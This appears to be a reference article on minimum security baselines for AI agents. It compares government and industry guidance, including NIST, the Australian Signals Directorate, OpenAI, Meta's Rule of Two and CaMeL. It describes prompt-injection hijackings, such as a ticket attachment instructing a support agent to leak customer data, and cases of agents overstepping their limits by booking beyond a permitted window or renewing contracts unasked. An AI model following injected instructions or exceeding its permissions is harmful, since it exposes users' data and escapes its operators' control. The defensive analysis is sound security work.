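# Minimum security baselines for AI agents

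## What a minimum security baseline is and why agents complicate it

A minimum security baseline for AI agents is the smallest set of checkable requirements that every agent in scope must meet before anyone deploys it. Governments, industry groups and large buyers have for years written such lists for federal computer systems, business software and household devices that connect to the internet. Those lists mostly covered products that behave consistently. An AI agent is a system built around one or more language models that pursues a goal by using tools and taking actions, with some autonomy. Agents are harder to write a baseline for because their behavior can vary from one run to the next. Anyone who wants a baseline for agents has to decide what to include, how to score an agent's runs if the baseline sets a pass mark, and who can persuade or oblige others to adopt it.

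### What counts as an agent

A baseline's definition of "agent" determines which systems have to comply. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025), a report on an expert workshop convened by Palo Alto Networks, RAND and Schmidt Sciences, defines agents by their composition. Under this definition, an agent is any compound system of interconnected elements, including one or more foundation language models, that work together to achieve goals, typically with some autonomy, memory and tools. An analyst can then examine each element and each connection, and can reuse existing security models for the parts that are not AI. The report rejects a definition by behaviour (the system plans, acts and remembers) because it would include a program trained to play Atari games, which poses quite different risks. It also rejects a definition by algorithm or degree of sophistication,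 because it would soon go out of date and people would disagree about where sophistication starts.

The language model takes in text and produces text. The harness, which US agencies call "scaffolding", is the ordinary software around the model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. A tool is a function that the model can call through the harness, such as one that queries a database or sends an email. Memory is whatever the system stores and later adds to the model's context. *Elements of agentic systems*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, lists much the same components, plus the agent's instructions.

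It is less clear where the agent stops and its environment begins. An agent acts on its own representation of the world, so anyone who can falsify that representation can change what the agent does. Nichols and colleagues suggest several nested boundaries, such as one around an agent's sub-agents and another around all the agents a user controls. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets a more practical limit. It covers systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves and excludes chatbots that do not act autonomously. It would therefore cover an agent that issues refunds but not a chatbot that only answers questions about them.

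In American documents from autumn 2026, "SI agent" is a new term for an AI agent. SI stands for "super intelligence", but an SI agent need not be any more capable than an AI agent. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines SI agents in nearly the words that NIST had used for AI agents in January. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, a September 2026 executive order required federal agencies to use the new term.

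### A support agent and a hostile attachment

Docker's *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads incoming tickets, queries a customer database and sends messages. A ticket arrives with an attachment containing a hidden instruction to query the database and send the customer data to an outside address. Docker sells software for confining agents, so it has an interest in emphasizing the danger, but the scenario requires no unusual assumptions. The company had good reasons to give the agent every permission the attacker needs.

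A prompt injection is text that a third party places in an agent's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. According to NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, current agents are vulnerable because they generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and the outside data for the task into a single input. NIST considers this a new form of an old fault, the lack of a clear separation between instructions and data. Agents have this fault because the language models they use have it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email aimed at the agent that monitors the mailbox.

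If the support agent sends the data, the injection has become an agent hijacking, because the agent has carried out the attacker's task. Not all writers distinguish the two terms. NIST's evaluation team first described hijacking as one type of indirect prompt injection (an injection that arrives through data, such as a file or a web page), and NIST later used the terms as synonyms. The vocabulary is still changing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a new draft of NIST's taxonomy and glossary of attacks, was published in November. Using "injection" for the attempt and "hijacking" for the success helps avoid counting an attachment that the agent ignored as a breach.

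Least privilege, the oldest idea that applies here, means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. An agent handling a ticket about a late parcel might get permission to read one customer's orders for a few minutes, whereas a standing login would let it read every customer's orders.

### Standards, controls, baselines and certificates

People use "standard" and "guideline" loosely, and much of the confusion about agent security comes from treating advice as though someone had tested products against it. A standard is a document that a recognised body has agreed and published, with provisions that a product can meet or fail. A guideline is advice, such as the ten key practices that NIST, NSA and CISA describe as voluntary. A guideline can still become binding if a law or contract requires people to follow it, so a document's title is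 not enough to show whether it is binding.

A control is a specific technical or organisational safeguard that someone can implement and check. In NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020), a baseline is a predefined set of controls, chosen from a much larger catalogue, that serves as the minimum for a class of systems. Organisations then tailor the baseline by adding, removing or adjusting controls to suit a particular system. An overlay tailors a baseline for a group of similar systems or a community of users. NIST recommends overlays where a technology departs from the assumptions behind the ordinary baselines. Agents depart from those assumptions, and NIST has planned overlays for them, but as of early December 2026 these had not appeared on its project page.

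Certification is a further step, in which a separate body attests that a product meets a standard. It takes supporting documents and time as well as a set of requirements. The European standards organisation ETSI sets out its requirements for consumer devices in EN 303 645. ETSI's *Consumer IoT security* lists two companion documents, a guide with sample implementations for manufacturers and an assessment specification that ETSI intends as input to a future EU certification scheme. IECEE is an international certification system for electrical equipment. Its *ETSI-EN-303-645:2020* records that the system added the standard in August 2023, three years after ETSI issued it in June 2020.

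### What "minimum" has meant elsewhere

EN 303 645, ETSI's security standard for consumer internet-connected devices, is probably the closest thing to a success story. When Pandza and Meister presented it, they quoted a manufacturer who complained of a "jungle of guidance out there, with no common baseline", and said the standard aimed to raise all consumer devices from near zero to a good level of security. They also said its provisions cover every major large-scale attack on such devices up to then, including Mirai, which turned household gadgets into a network for attacking others. Nordic Semiconductor's *Cyber security for consumer Internet of Things* lists the 2020 edition's 13 requirements. The first bans universal default passwords, and others concern vulnerability reports and software updates. ETSI wrote many provisions as outcomes, so manufacturers can choose how to meet them. *Consumer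 IoT*, from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI), notes that the standard is generic enough to cover both a smart watch and a smart washing machine. ETSI supports extra standards for sectors that need something more specific. The current edition, ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), keeps the "baseline requirements" label.

The baselines in SP 800-53B are much longer. An agency rates the harm that would follow if a system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability, giving each a rating of low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings determines the baseline for the whole system. By the unofficial count in cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, the low baseline has 149 controls and enhancements (additions that strengthen a control), the moderate baseline has 287 and the high baseline has 370. Even the low baseline is less strict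 than the word "minimum" suggests, because an agency may remove a control if it records a sound reason and the responsible official approves, unless law or policy requires that control.

The Minimum Viable Secure Product, or MVSP, is a checklist for business software that Google and its partners launched in October 2021 (Google, 2023). According to Acs Kurucz, it has 25 controls. Under the rule in MVSP's *Minimum Viable Secure Product*, contributors must leave out a control if they could consider a vendor secure without it. The checklist is short enough for a buyer to paste into a request for proposals, and small firms that cannot yet afford a full compliance audit use it to assess themselves. The first item in MVSP's 2022 edition asks a company to publish a contact for security reports on its website, which anyone with a browser can verify.

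From these precedents one can extract four tests of a good minimum:

- The list has few items.
- Every item applies to every product in scope.
- A small organisation can afford to comply.
- An outsider can check the result.

The ETSI standard and MVSP do fairly well on all four. The federal low baseline fails the first and barely meets the third. NIST partly concedes this when it warns that municipalities, first responders and small businesses may lack the resources that the baselines assume. The federal baseline remains in use because US law requires agencies to implement a minimum set of controls, and agencies generally have the staff to do it. A voluntary baseline for agents would need to look more like the lists of 13 or 25 items.

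The precedents are good evidence that people can agree on and adopt a minimum, but much weaker evidence that short lists prevent harm. Google reported in 2023 that nearly half of third parties fail two or more MVSP controls. This shows that the list is not trivial, but the figure measures compliance and doesn't compare breaches at firms that pass with breaches at firms that fail.

### Where agents break the pattern

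Under all three precedents, a checker can inspect a product for something definite, such as a universal default password, and expect the result to hold for a while. An agent given the same task twice may do different things, because the model's output is probabilistic. NIST demonstrated this in January 2025 with five attack tasks against an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% when the testers allowed 25 attempts, so an outside checker can learn little from one clean run. The model and the percentages are long out of date, but model output is still probabilistic. Testers also can't calculate the success rate over many attempts from the single-attempt rate alone. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the average after 25 attempts would have been close to 100%, so some of the attacks must have kept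 failing however often the team repeated them.

An agent can also change while keeping the same name. In ordinary software, defenders can use version numbers to identify which releases contain a known flaw. Nichols and colleagues point out that an agent's parts have separate versions, that small changes to a model's weights can greatly alter its behaviour, and that memory keeps changing the agent after release. Docker adds that prompts, tools and permissions can change too. A support agent that passed an assessment in March could be running on a different model by June, with the same logo and harness. Nichols and colleagues propose locking the parts that can be locked (source code, settings, the model endpoint) and running standard test suites to detect when an agent has drifted. A certificate would then have to specify a configuration, and somebody would have to decide which changes void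 it.

Agents also typically work with borrowed authority, under credentials that belong to a person or a company. According to Biometric Update, when credentials are shared, nobody can tell what acted, for whom and with what authority. Security engineers have long called one form of this problem the "confused deputy", a program with legitimate powers that someone else tricks into using them. The support agent is a confused deputy if it follows instructions in the attachment, since the database receives a valid query from an authorised account. Traditional access controls work on users, files and ports, without regard to purpose, and the company cannot shut the agent out of the database because the agent needs it to answer tickets. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out NIST's starting point for a remedy in October, but NIST acknowledges that current technology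 does not yet satisfy all ten tenets.

NIST says the federal baselines do not address insider threats or systems that communicate across security domains, and that organisations facing either will probably need additional controls. An agent that holds company credentials and reads attachments from strangers comes close to being both an insider threat and a cross-domain system.

The last difficulty is that an agent can complete its task and do damage in the same run. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) recounts an Australian case in which an assistant booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted time window and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user got what they had asked for, and the report mentions no attacker. Nichols and colleagues distinguish the success of a task from the integrity of the goal, using the example of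 an agent that compares health insurance plans. If the agent misses an important fact, it may have failed at the task while still pursuing the user's goal. If someone has set it up to steer everyone towards one plan, it is not pursuing the user's goal, even if the user would have picked that plan anyway.

A baseline therefore has to address harm from attackers and harm from models that no one has compromised. NIST's January notice lists uncompromised models among the risks, alongside attacks and planted backdoors. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's limits or oversight. They count an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The hijacked support agent's data leak is not a control incident, because the attacker instructed it. The agent might even answer the customer's question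 correctly and close the ticket before it sends the data out, and a manager who counts resolved tickets would then record the case as a success.

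## Arguments from design: which controls an agent cannot do without

A company could try to stop the support agent's leak inside the model, by training or instructing it to ignore the hidden instruction. It could also work outside the model, by limiting what the agent can do once it has read the attachment. The main argument from design is that a minimum baseline should rest on limits outside the model. It has five steps:

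1. Agents read text that other people can write.
2. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data.
3. An attacker who can write some of that text will therefore sometimes steer the agent.
4. The harm that follows depends on what the agent has permission to do.
5. A minimum should therefore cover the agent's permissions, and software outside the model should enforce them.

### How well the premises hold

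Agents read other people's text unless their owners control every input, as with a coding agent that reads only files from the company's own engineers. Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can simply email an assistant that reads its user's mail.

The claim about instructions and data needs more support, because models are improving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the mechanism in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which is Perplexity's response to NIST's January request for information. Perplexity runs AI agents for millions of users. An application labels each piece of text with a role, such as "system" or "user", but the model still receives the single combined input that NIST described. Training teaches the model to give some roles priority,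 but nothing in its architecture stops it from following a low-priority passage. Li and colleagues call role boundaries "a learned convention rather than a hard security guarantee". They add that models tend to favour recent text and that training for helpfulness makes them more compliant. Some researchers are trying to mark roles inside the model's numerical representation of each token, which could eventually weaken the claim.

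The premise is only that models do not *reliably* separate instructions from data, so one model resisting every attack in a benchmark does not refute it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacked tasks against GPT-5.5 with no outside defence, and none of the attacks succeeded. They warn against reading this as immunity, since the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, and they cite a large competition in which attackers had some success against every frontier model.

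A company might instead screen the text before the model reads it. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep rewording the injection until one version passes. Li and colleagues raise the problem of false alarms. Suppose an agent reads a million attachments, 100 of which carry an injection, and a filter catches 95% of the injections while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless files. The filter flags 95 attacks and 9,999 harmless files, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, and five attacks get through.

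The fourth premise is mostly right. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, distinguishes an agent's "reachable surface", meaning everything it can read, change or contact, from its "effective blast radius", meaning the harm that remains possible with the controls in force. A hijacked agent with no access to customer records cannot leak them. But some harm needs no special permission. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys from one vendor when another offers the same quality for less. Limits on permissions also do little to prevent misleading answers, which Li and colleagues note can lead people into bad decisions elsewhere.

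The argument shows that an agent with dangerous permissions needs at least one control that works even when the model has been fooled. It leaves open whether such a control is enough and whether training and filters are also useful.

Li and colleagues reach a similar position from an operator's side. They describe layered defences in which filters reduce the number of attacks that reach the model, training makes the remaining attacks harder, and sandboxes (closed environments for running the agent) limit the damage. Behind these they want a "deterministic" layer, meaning ordinary code that blocks a prohibited action whatever the model outputs. Their examples include lists of allowed tools, rate limits on payments or deletions, and checks on the format of a tool's arguments. They rate tool allowlists and human confirmation as the most mature defences in use, and say that neither filters nor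 model training offers reliable protection alone. The response reports no measurements from Perplexity's own products, so it is best read as informed opinion, though not an unusual one. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to NIST widely agreed that basic security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

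Ordinary code also avoids test results that vary from run to run, since a $50 refund limit should work the same way next week.

### Limits on combinations of permissions

The simplest design rules restrict combinations of permissions rather than individual ones. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can steal data by planting instructions in the untrusted content to fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

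External communication includes more than email. Willison notes that a tool can also leak data by requesting a web address, loading an image or offering a link for the user to click, because the address can contain the stolen data. A single tool can provide all three parts of the trifecta. In his example, a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish changes that exposed what it had found. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the channel that let data out, but they cannot do this for users who assemble their own agents from different companies' tools.

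Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design requirement. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Under the Rule of Two, an agent that needs all three properties must not run autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The last property is wider than Willison's, because "changing state" includes deleting a file or making a payment. The rule therefore covers sabotage and fraud as well as theft.

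Because the limit applies to a single session, an agent can do part of its work in one session and start the next with an empty context. A hostile web page from the first session then has no influence on the second, provided the agent doesn't carry the page over in its memory. Meta also allows some changes within a session. For example, an agent could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

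Both rules are easy to explain and to check from a list of the agent's tools, which makes them good candidates for a baseline, but they are crude. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can send mail, but has no access to private data, satisfies the Rule of Two and could still send spam from the company's address. Meta lists spam, the agent's own mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems its rule does not solve, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

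### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design from 2025, lets an agent read hostile text and still act by keeping that text away from the part that decides what to do. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it, a "privileged" model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools and writes a short Python program that sets out every step. A "quarantined" model handles the untrusted text, for instance by summarising an email, but cannot call any tools. A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and can check a security policy before each tool call.

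An injected instruction can then change the summary, but it can't add a step to a program that already exists. It can still influence which planned branches the program takes and corrupt the data that passes through a legitimate step. Suppose the support agent's program extracts an order number from the ticket, looks up the order and replies to the sender. An attacker who supplies someone else's order number could receive that person's details without altering the plan. The security policies are meant to prevent this, for example by blocking replies that contain private data the recipient has no right to read.

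Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They tested it on 112 industrial tasks that an orchestrating agent delegates to four specialised agents, with each agent running CaMeL. They set no data-flow policies in these runs, so the figures measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote the paper, also helped design CaMeL, which makes this unflattering result somewhat more credible.

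Most of the failures occurred because a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already written into its program, while an ordinary agent can look at a result and decide that it needs another tool. The gap was smaller for the strongest models, perhaps because they write better programs, but 13.4 points is still a large loss to impose on every agent in a minimum baseline. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five mostly small models and also found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five.

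The protection can also disappear when a company connects several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system from an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. They hid an instruction in the database. The orchestrator's planner never saw it, but the orchestrator's program pasted the database summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The remedy is to send data between agents through a separate channel that the receiving planner cannot read. This lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

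### Checks on each tool call and human approval

A less drastic design leaves the agent free to plan as it goes and checks each tool call against a policy before it runs. The policy can cover the tool, its arguments or where an argument came from. OpenAI recommends placing each check as close as possible to the effect it limits, so the payment system should enforce the payment limit. A check inside the harness does not enforce that limit if the agent can reach the payment system by another route.

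The loss in task completion depends heavily on how much the user has specified. Ma and colleagues tested Progent, a system that restricts tool calls to those that fit the user's request. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of fairly well-defined tasks, Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 points. On AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini's completion rate fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a stronger one might write better policies, but the reason for the drop would apply to any model. If a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, no model can tell from the request alone which tools the agent will need. A policy derived from that request often permits only reading, so it blocks the user's tasks as well as the attacker's.

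ROPE, another system in the same comparison, allows a sensitive argument, such as a payment recipient, only if its value traces back to the user. Completion of the open-ended tasks fell much less, from 46.7% to 43.3% with GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 25.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests that a narrow check on where a recipient or amount came from may let agents complete more tasks than a list of permitted tools does. AutoDojo and ROPE share several authors, so an independent test would be useful.

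Human approval lets a person decide whether an agent's action goes ahead. OpenAI advises companies to show the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, since a reviewer can tell little from the name of a familiar service about what the agent will do with it. Approval may also come too late to prevent a disclosure. In OpenAI's example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each message. The approval controls the sending, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another permitted route.

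### The support agent under each control

The support agent has the whole trifecta because it reads strangers' tickets, queries the customer database and sends messages. It can't realistically avoid untrusted content, since its job is to read those tickets. Blocking attachments would not help much, because an attacker could put the instruction in the ticket itself. The remaining options differ mostly in what work the agent could no longer do.

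| Control | Effect on the leak | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for injected text | Stops some attempts | Harmless tickets that the filter flags |
| No database access | Stops it | Every answer that depends on an order or account |
| Database access only for the ticket's customer | Reduces it to one customer's record | Questions that involve several accounts |
| Messages only to the address on that customer's account | Stops it, if there is no other route out | Messages to couriers, suppliers or a customer's new address |
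| CaMeL | Stops the attachment from adding a query or recipient | Tickets whose next step becomes clear only on reading |
| Human approval of every message | Stops it if the reviewer notices the recipient | Immediate replies, and staff time |

Restricting recipients is the single control that stops this leak with the least disruption. Software outside the model would take the address from the customer's account, and the agent could not change it. The company would also have to block web requests and any links or images the agent composes, because information could leak through them too. Most support work would continue, and the agent could ask a member of staff to send the occasional message to a courier.

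This control fails when the attacker is a registered customer, because the agent could collect other people's records and send them to the attacker's own account address, which the rule permits. Limiting database access to the records of the ticket's customer prevents this and takes little extra work. Both restrictions apply least privilege, and neither requires anyone to recognise an injection.

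### Objections

Many valuable agents need untrusted input, private data and the power to act at the same time. Meta acknowledges this, and expects problems with background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective. But permissions can usually be narrowed rather than removed. The support agent in the example above keeps all three, but in a form too narrow for the attacker to use. This works less well for a general assistant that might have to write to anyone about anything. The Rule of Two requires such agents to be supervised, and a company that refuses to supervise them is accepting the risk.

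One objection to supervision is that people approve requests without reading them. Li and colleagues say that frequent prompts cause fatigue and careless approval, and Meta mentions users who blindly confirm a warning. Neither gives data on how often this happens, but the concern is plausible, and products are already moving away from constant prompts. Willison noted in 2026 that Anthropic was making "auto mode", in which its coding agent Claude Code asks for approval less often, the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Li and colleagues suggest asking only when an action's estimated risk exceeds a threshold set by the user, and sending periodic summaries of the other actions. People should pay more attention to each request if there are fewer of them, but the scheme then depends on the risk estimate. A baseline would do better to require approval for a short, fixed list of consequential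 actions than for every action.

A harder objection to answer is that a fixed policy cannot check whether a permitted action serves the task. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The vendor and the amount are both within policy, but nobody asked the agent to enter a contract. OpenAI's answer is to tie permissions to the task and require separate approval for new commitments. This helps where someone can describe the task in advance, as with routine invoices, but much less with the open-ended requests on which Progent did so badly. A second model could review the agent's actions and flag odd ones, but OpenAI says that such advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. A minimum built on permissions will therefore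 let some unwanted actions through, and its limits should keep those actions small or reversible.

Finally, a capable agent may find gaps in the controls, with or without an attacker's help. OpenAI warns that a command shell combined with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. CaMeL's interpreter has a known flaw that can let it keep treating a value as trusted even though the value depends on an untrusted condition. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their extension inherits this flaw, and add that classical confinement methods may be insufficient for more strategic agents. Ordinary software faults are also a risk, and Li and colleagues cite a 2026 vulnerability that let an attacker take over a local agent with one click, without involving the model's behaviour.

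These are good reasons to put controls where the agent cannot modify them, such as in the database or the payment system, and to test combinations of tools, but they do little to justify relying on the model instead of on such controls. If an agent is able and inclined to break out of a sandbox, its training has already failed, and removing the sandbox would make matters worse.

### One floor or several

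The case for a universal floor is mainly practical. Everyone knows which requirements apply, a buyer can check them quickly, and a developer cannot avoid a requirement by describing an agent as low-risk. An agent could also move into a higher tier without anyone deciding that it should, because, as OpenAI notes, a connector that only reads data today may gain the ability to write after an update.

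A universal baseline has to suit the least dangerous agent it covers. Requiring human approval for every external action would burden an agent that searches public web pages, with no clear benefit. But a baseline limited to what that agent needs would do little to secure an agent that moves money.

Tiers avoid this, provided that the criterion is easy to apply. The Rule of Two already works as a two-tier scheme, in which an agent may run unsupervised unless it has all three risky properties. OpenAI recommends stronger controls as potential impact grows, and its guide offers a useful measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential thing an agent can do before another independent decision. This measure takes into account both access and autonomy. A support agent that drafts refunds for a person to approve has the same access to orders as one that pays refunds itself,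 but a much smaller maximum completed effect.

Li and colleagues propose finer-grained controls for the deterministic layer. Each agent would have permissions based on its role and a limit on the total risk of its actions. A support agent, for example, might issue small refunds freely until they reached a daily total, after which each one would need approval. The limit would catch risk that builds up over many small actions, which a check on single calls would miss. However, someone has to assign the risk scores, and Li and colleagues present the combination of role permissions and risk limits as a direction for research.

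The most workable arrangement is probably a short baseline for every agent, with additional controls for agents that can do more damage. The baseline would contain the controls that make the others possible: a named owner, a separate identity for each agent, a list of permitted tools enforced by ordinary software, a record of the agent's actions, and a way for staff to stop it and withdraw its credentials. OpenAI stresses that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations, because a credential already issued to another service may keep working after the agent has stopped. Whether an agent also needs restrictions on recipients, approval of payments or separation of plans from data would depend on the largest effect it could complete. No experiment has compared this arrangement with a single baseline for all agents, so the case for it rests on cost and the design argument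 above.

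## What published baselines require

Most of the guidance that governments and companies published in 2026 contains nearly every item in such a short baseline. The documents differ in what they add, how far they rely on human approval, and whether anyone checks compliance. Few contain requirements in the strict sense. Standards use "shall" for what an organisation must do to comply and "should" for recommendations, and guidance on agents so far mostly uses "should".

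### Guidance from governments

The broadest official text is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, on cyber.gov.au. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA and the NSA from the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, and each part lists the readers it suits best. The agencies give more than 100 "recommended best practices" but no procedure for checking whether organisations follow them.

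The agencies' strictest advice, given near the start, is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this rules out a support agent that reads a customer database. But the agencies also explain how to secure agents that approve payments or handle critical records, so they evidently expect many organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they advise.

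One of their scenarios involves a support agent much like Docker's. The agent sorts tickets and looks up account information. The company has added a scheduling component from another firm without reviewing its privileges, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on the old "allow" decision and calls account functions that should need a fresh check. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Two of the recommended practices would have helped: checking authorisation at every request, and separating agents so that one compromise does not spread.

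Appendix A is the closest thing to a minimum baseline in the guidance. It lists 18 prerequisites for organisations to meet before they adopt agents, including strong authentication, least privilege, credentials that expire when the job ends, a sandboxed environment, threat modelling and a tested incident response plan. Most of them would suit any business software. The appendix omits human approval, a registry of agents and adversarial testing, although the main text recommends all three. An organisation could therefore meet all 18 prerequisites and still let an agent make an irreversible payment without human approval.

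Some prerequisites are also hard to check. One is that organisations use components only in systems the owner "fully understands". Read strictly, that would exclude every agent, since nobody fully understands a large language model. An assessor would have to accept something weaker, such as a written description of what the agent can access.

NIST's ten design tenets are narrower and cover only identity and authorisation. Booth and his co-authors wrote them for organisations that build or buy identity systems for agents. As Biometric Update summarises them, the tenets call for every agent to have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. They also call for a person to step in when the risk is higher, for an agent's permissions to be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, and for its actions to be logged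 in a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. Organisations apply the tenets according to risk, and there is no conformity test. A practice guide with example implementations will follow, and NIST has not yet finished its separate control overlays for agents.

NIST intends the tenets to work in combination. For example, stopping a confused-deputy attack requires delegation, least privilege, separation of policy from the agent's decisions, and deterministic access decisions. A company could therefore score 75% on a checklist by implementing three of the four and still be open to the attack.

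Singapore's media and communications regulator launched a non-binding governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026, according to Inside Privacy. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) supplements the agency's 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems and addresses "system owners". The agency finalised it in June after a public consultation, and its measures are voluntary, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

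### Texts from companies and industry groups

The most detailed industry list comes from three security companies, Docker, Keycard and Snyk. Familusi, Manning and colleagues, in *Agent Baseline*, set out six outcomes and 35 controls for the people who run security in large organisations:

- **Discover** (7 controls): keep a register of agents, their owners, their components and what they can reach, and compare it with what is actually running.
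- **Constrain** (4): block unapproved agents and components, break up dangerous combinations of capabilities, and run agents in isolation.
- **Authorize** (9): tie each action to an identity and a purpose, and issue short-lived credentials for one task at a time.
- **Observe** (6): record each run from the original request to its result, and detect behaviour that departs from the task.
- **Validate** (4): test agents, their components and the code they produce, and check outcomes.
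- **Respond** (5): stop agents, revoke their authority, quarantine bad components and keep evidence.

Only one of the 35 controls, the one on profiles that limit what a class of agents can reach, uses "shall". The others describe what a system does, as in "Blocks affected agent versions", so the reader has to infer the obligation. No outside body checks compliance, but each outcome is listed with the evidence that would show it, such as blocked releases for Constrain and tested circuit breakers for Respond. Each control also has a permanent identifier that a buyer can cite in a contract or an audit finding.

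Some controls are much easier for an outsider to verify than others. An assessor can test RES-01, which covers stopping an agent and revoking its authority, by asking the company to stop an agent and then trying that agent's credentials. OBS-04 is harder to verify because it requires detecting harmful actions that are permitted but "clearly inconsistent with the intended task". A fixed policy could not solve this problem for OpenAI's invoice agent, and the baseline gives no method for solving it.

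OpenAI's guide of August 2026 is also for security chiefs. It is advisory throughout but includes a short list of the minimum records to collect: who started the work, which agent did it and on what task, the relevant context and policy, the tool action and its destination, any approvals and enforcement decisions, and the result, all linked to the company's existing security records. It ends with a seven-item checklist that runs from keeping an inventory to planning for intervention, and the item on testing alone could take a team months.

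The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of large AI developers, is a "preliminary overview" for developers, deployers and users. It contains no requirements, so citing it as a baseline would overstate what it is. It does suggest allowing outbound email only to approved recipients, which would stop the support agent's leak. The longer lists mostly express the same idea in general terms, such as limiting authority by task, target and data.

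Two non-profit organisations also publish lists that companies often use. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, names risks such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning. It helps companies decide what to test, but it does not set requirements that they can pass or fail. OWASP's separate verification standard for AI security does this with statements that a tester can confirm. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes a companion guide that applies its existing general controls to agents, so organisations that already use those controls do not have to run a second security programme for agents.

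### Commercial interests

The Agent Baseline calls for the kind of confinement that Docker sells, as well as identity and access controls, which Keycard sells, and security testing, which Snyk sells. It says that companies can extend their existing systems and do not need a new agent platform. However, it also describes its six outcomes as a "coverage test", and one of the three firms may be able to fill a gap that the test reveals.

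This is a reason to question the length of the list more than its contents. The six government agencies behind the Australian guidance have no products to sell, and they recommend most of the same controls, including a registry, short-lived credentials, sandboxes, logs and revocation. A control that appears only in vendors' texts deserves more suspicion. A pool of ready-made sandboxes that developers can claim, use and destroy may be one such control. It may be convenient, but it is hard to see why a minimum baseline would require it.

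OpenAI and the members of the Frontier Model Forum have a different interest because they supply the models. OpenAI's guide says that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. When OpenAI or another provider runs the agent platform, the guide makes the provider responsible for securing the service and isolating customers from one another, while the customer decides what data the agent can reach, what authority it has and when it needs approval. This division is sensible, but it was proposed by a provider, and a buyer might reasonably ask for more, such as notice before the provider changes the model.

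### The requirements compared

The table compares the five texts that cover controls for agents in the most detail. A dash means the item is outside the text's subject (identity, in the case of NIST's tenets).

| Requirement | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | NIST tenets (Booth) | Agent Baseline (Familusi and colleagues) | OpenAI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and identity | Registry; no access for unregistered agents | Separate, traceable identity | Registry above a risk threshold; separate identity | Inventory with owner and purpose; separate identity | Treats identity as an open problem |
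| Least privilege | Minimum scope; just-in-time credentials | Minimal, temporary, revocable access | Authority for one purpose and task | Access and duration limited to the task | Recommended, with a warning about usability |
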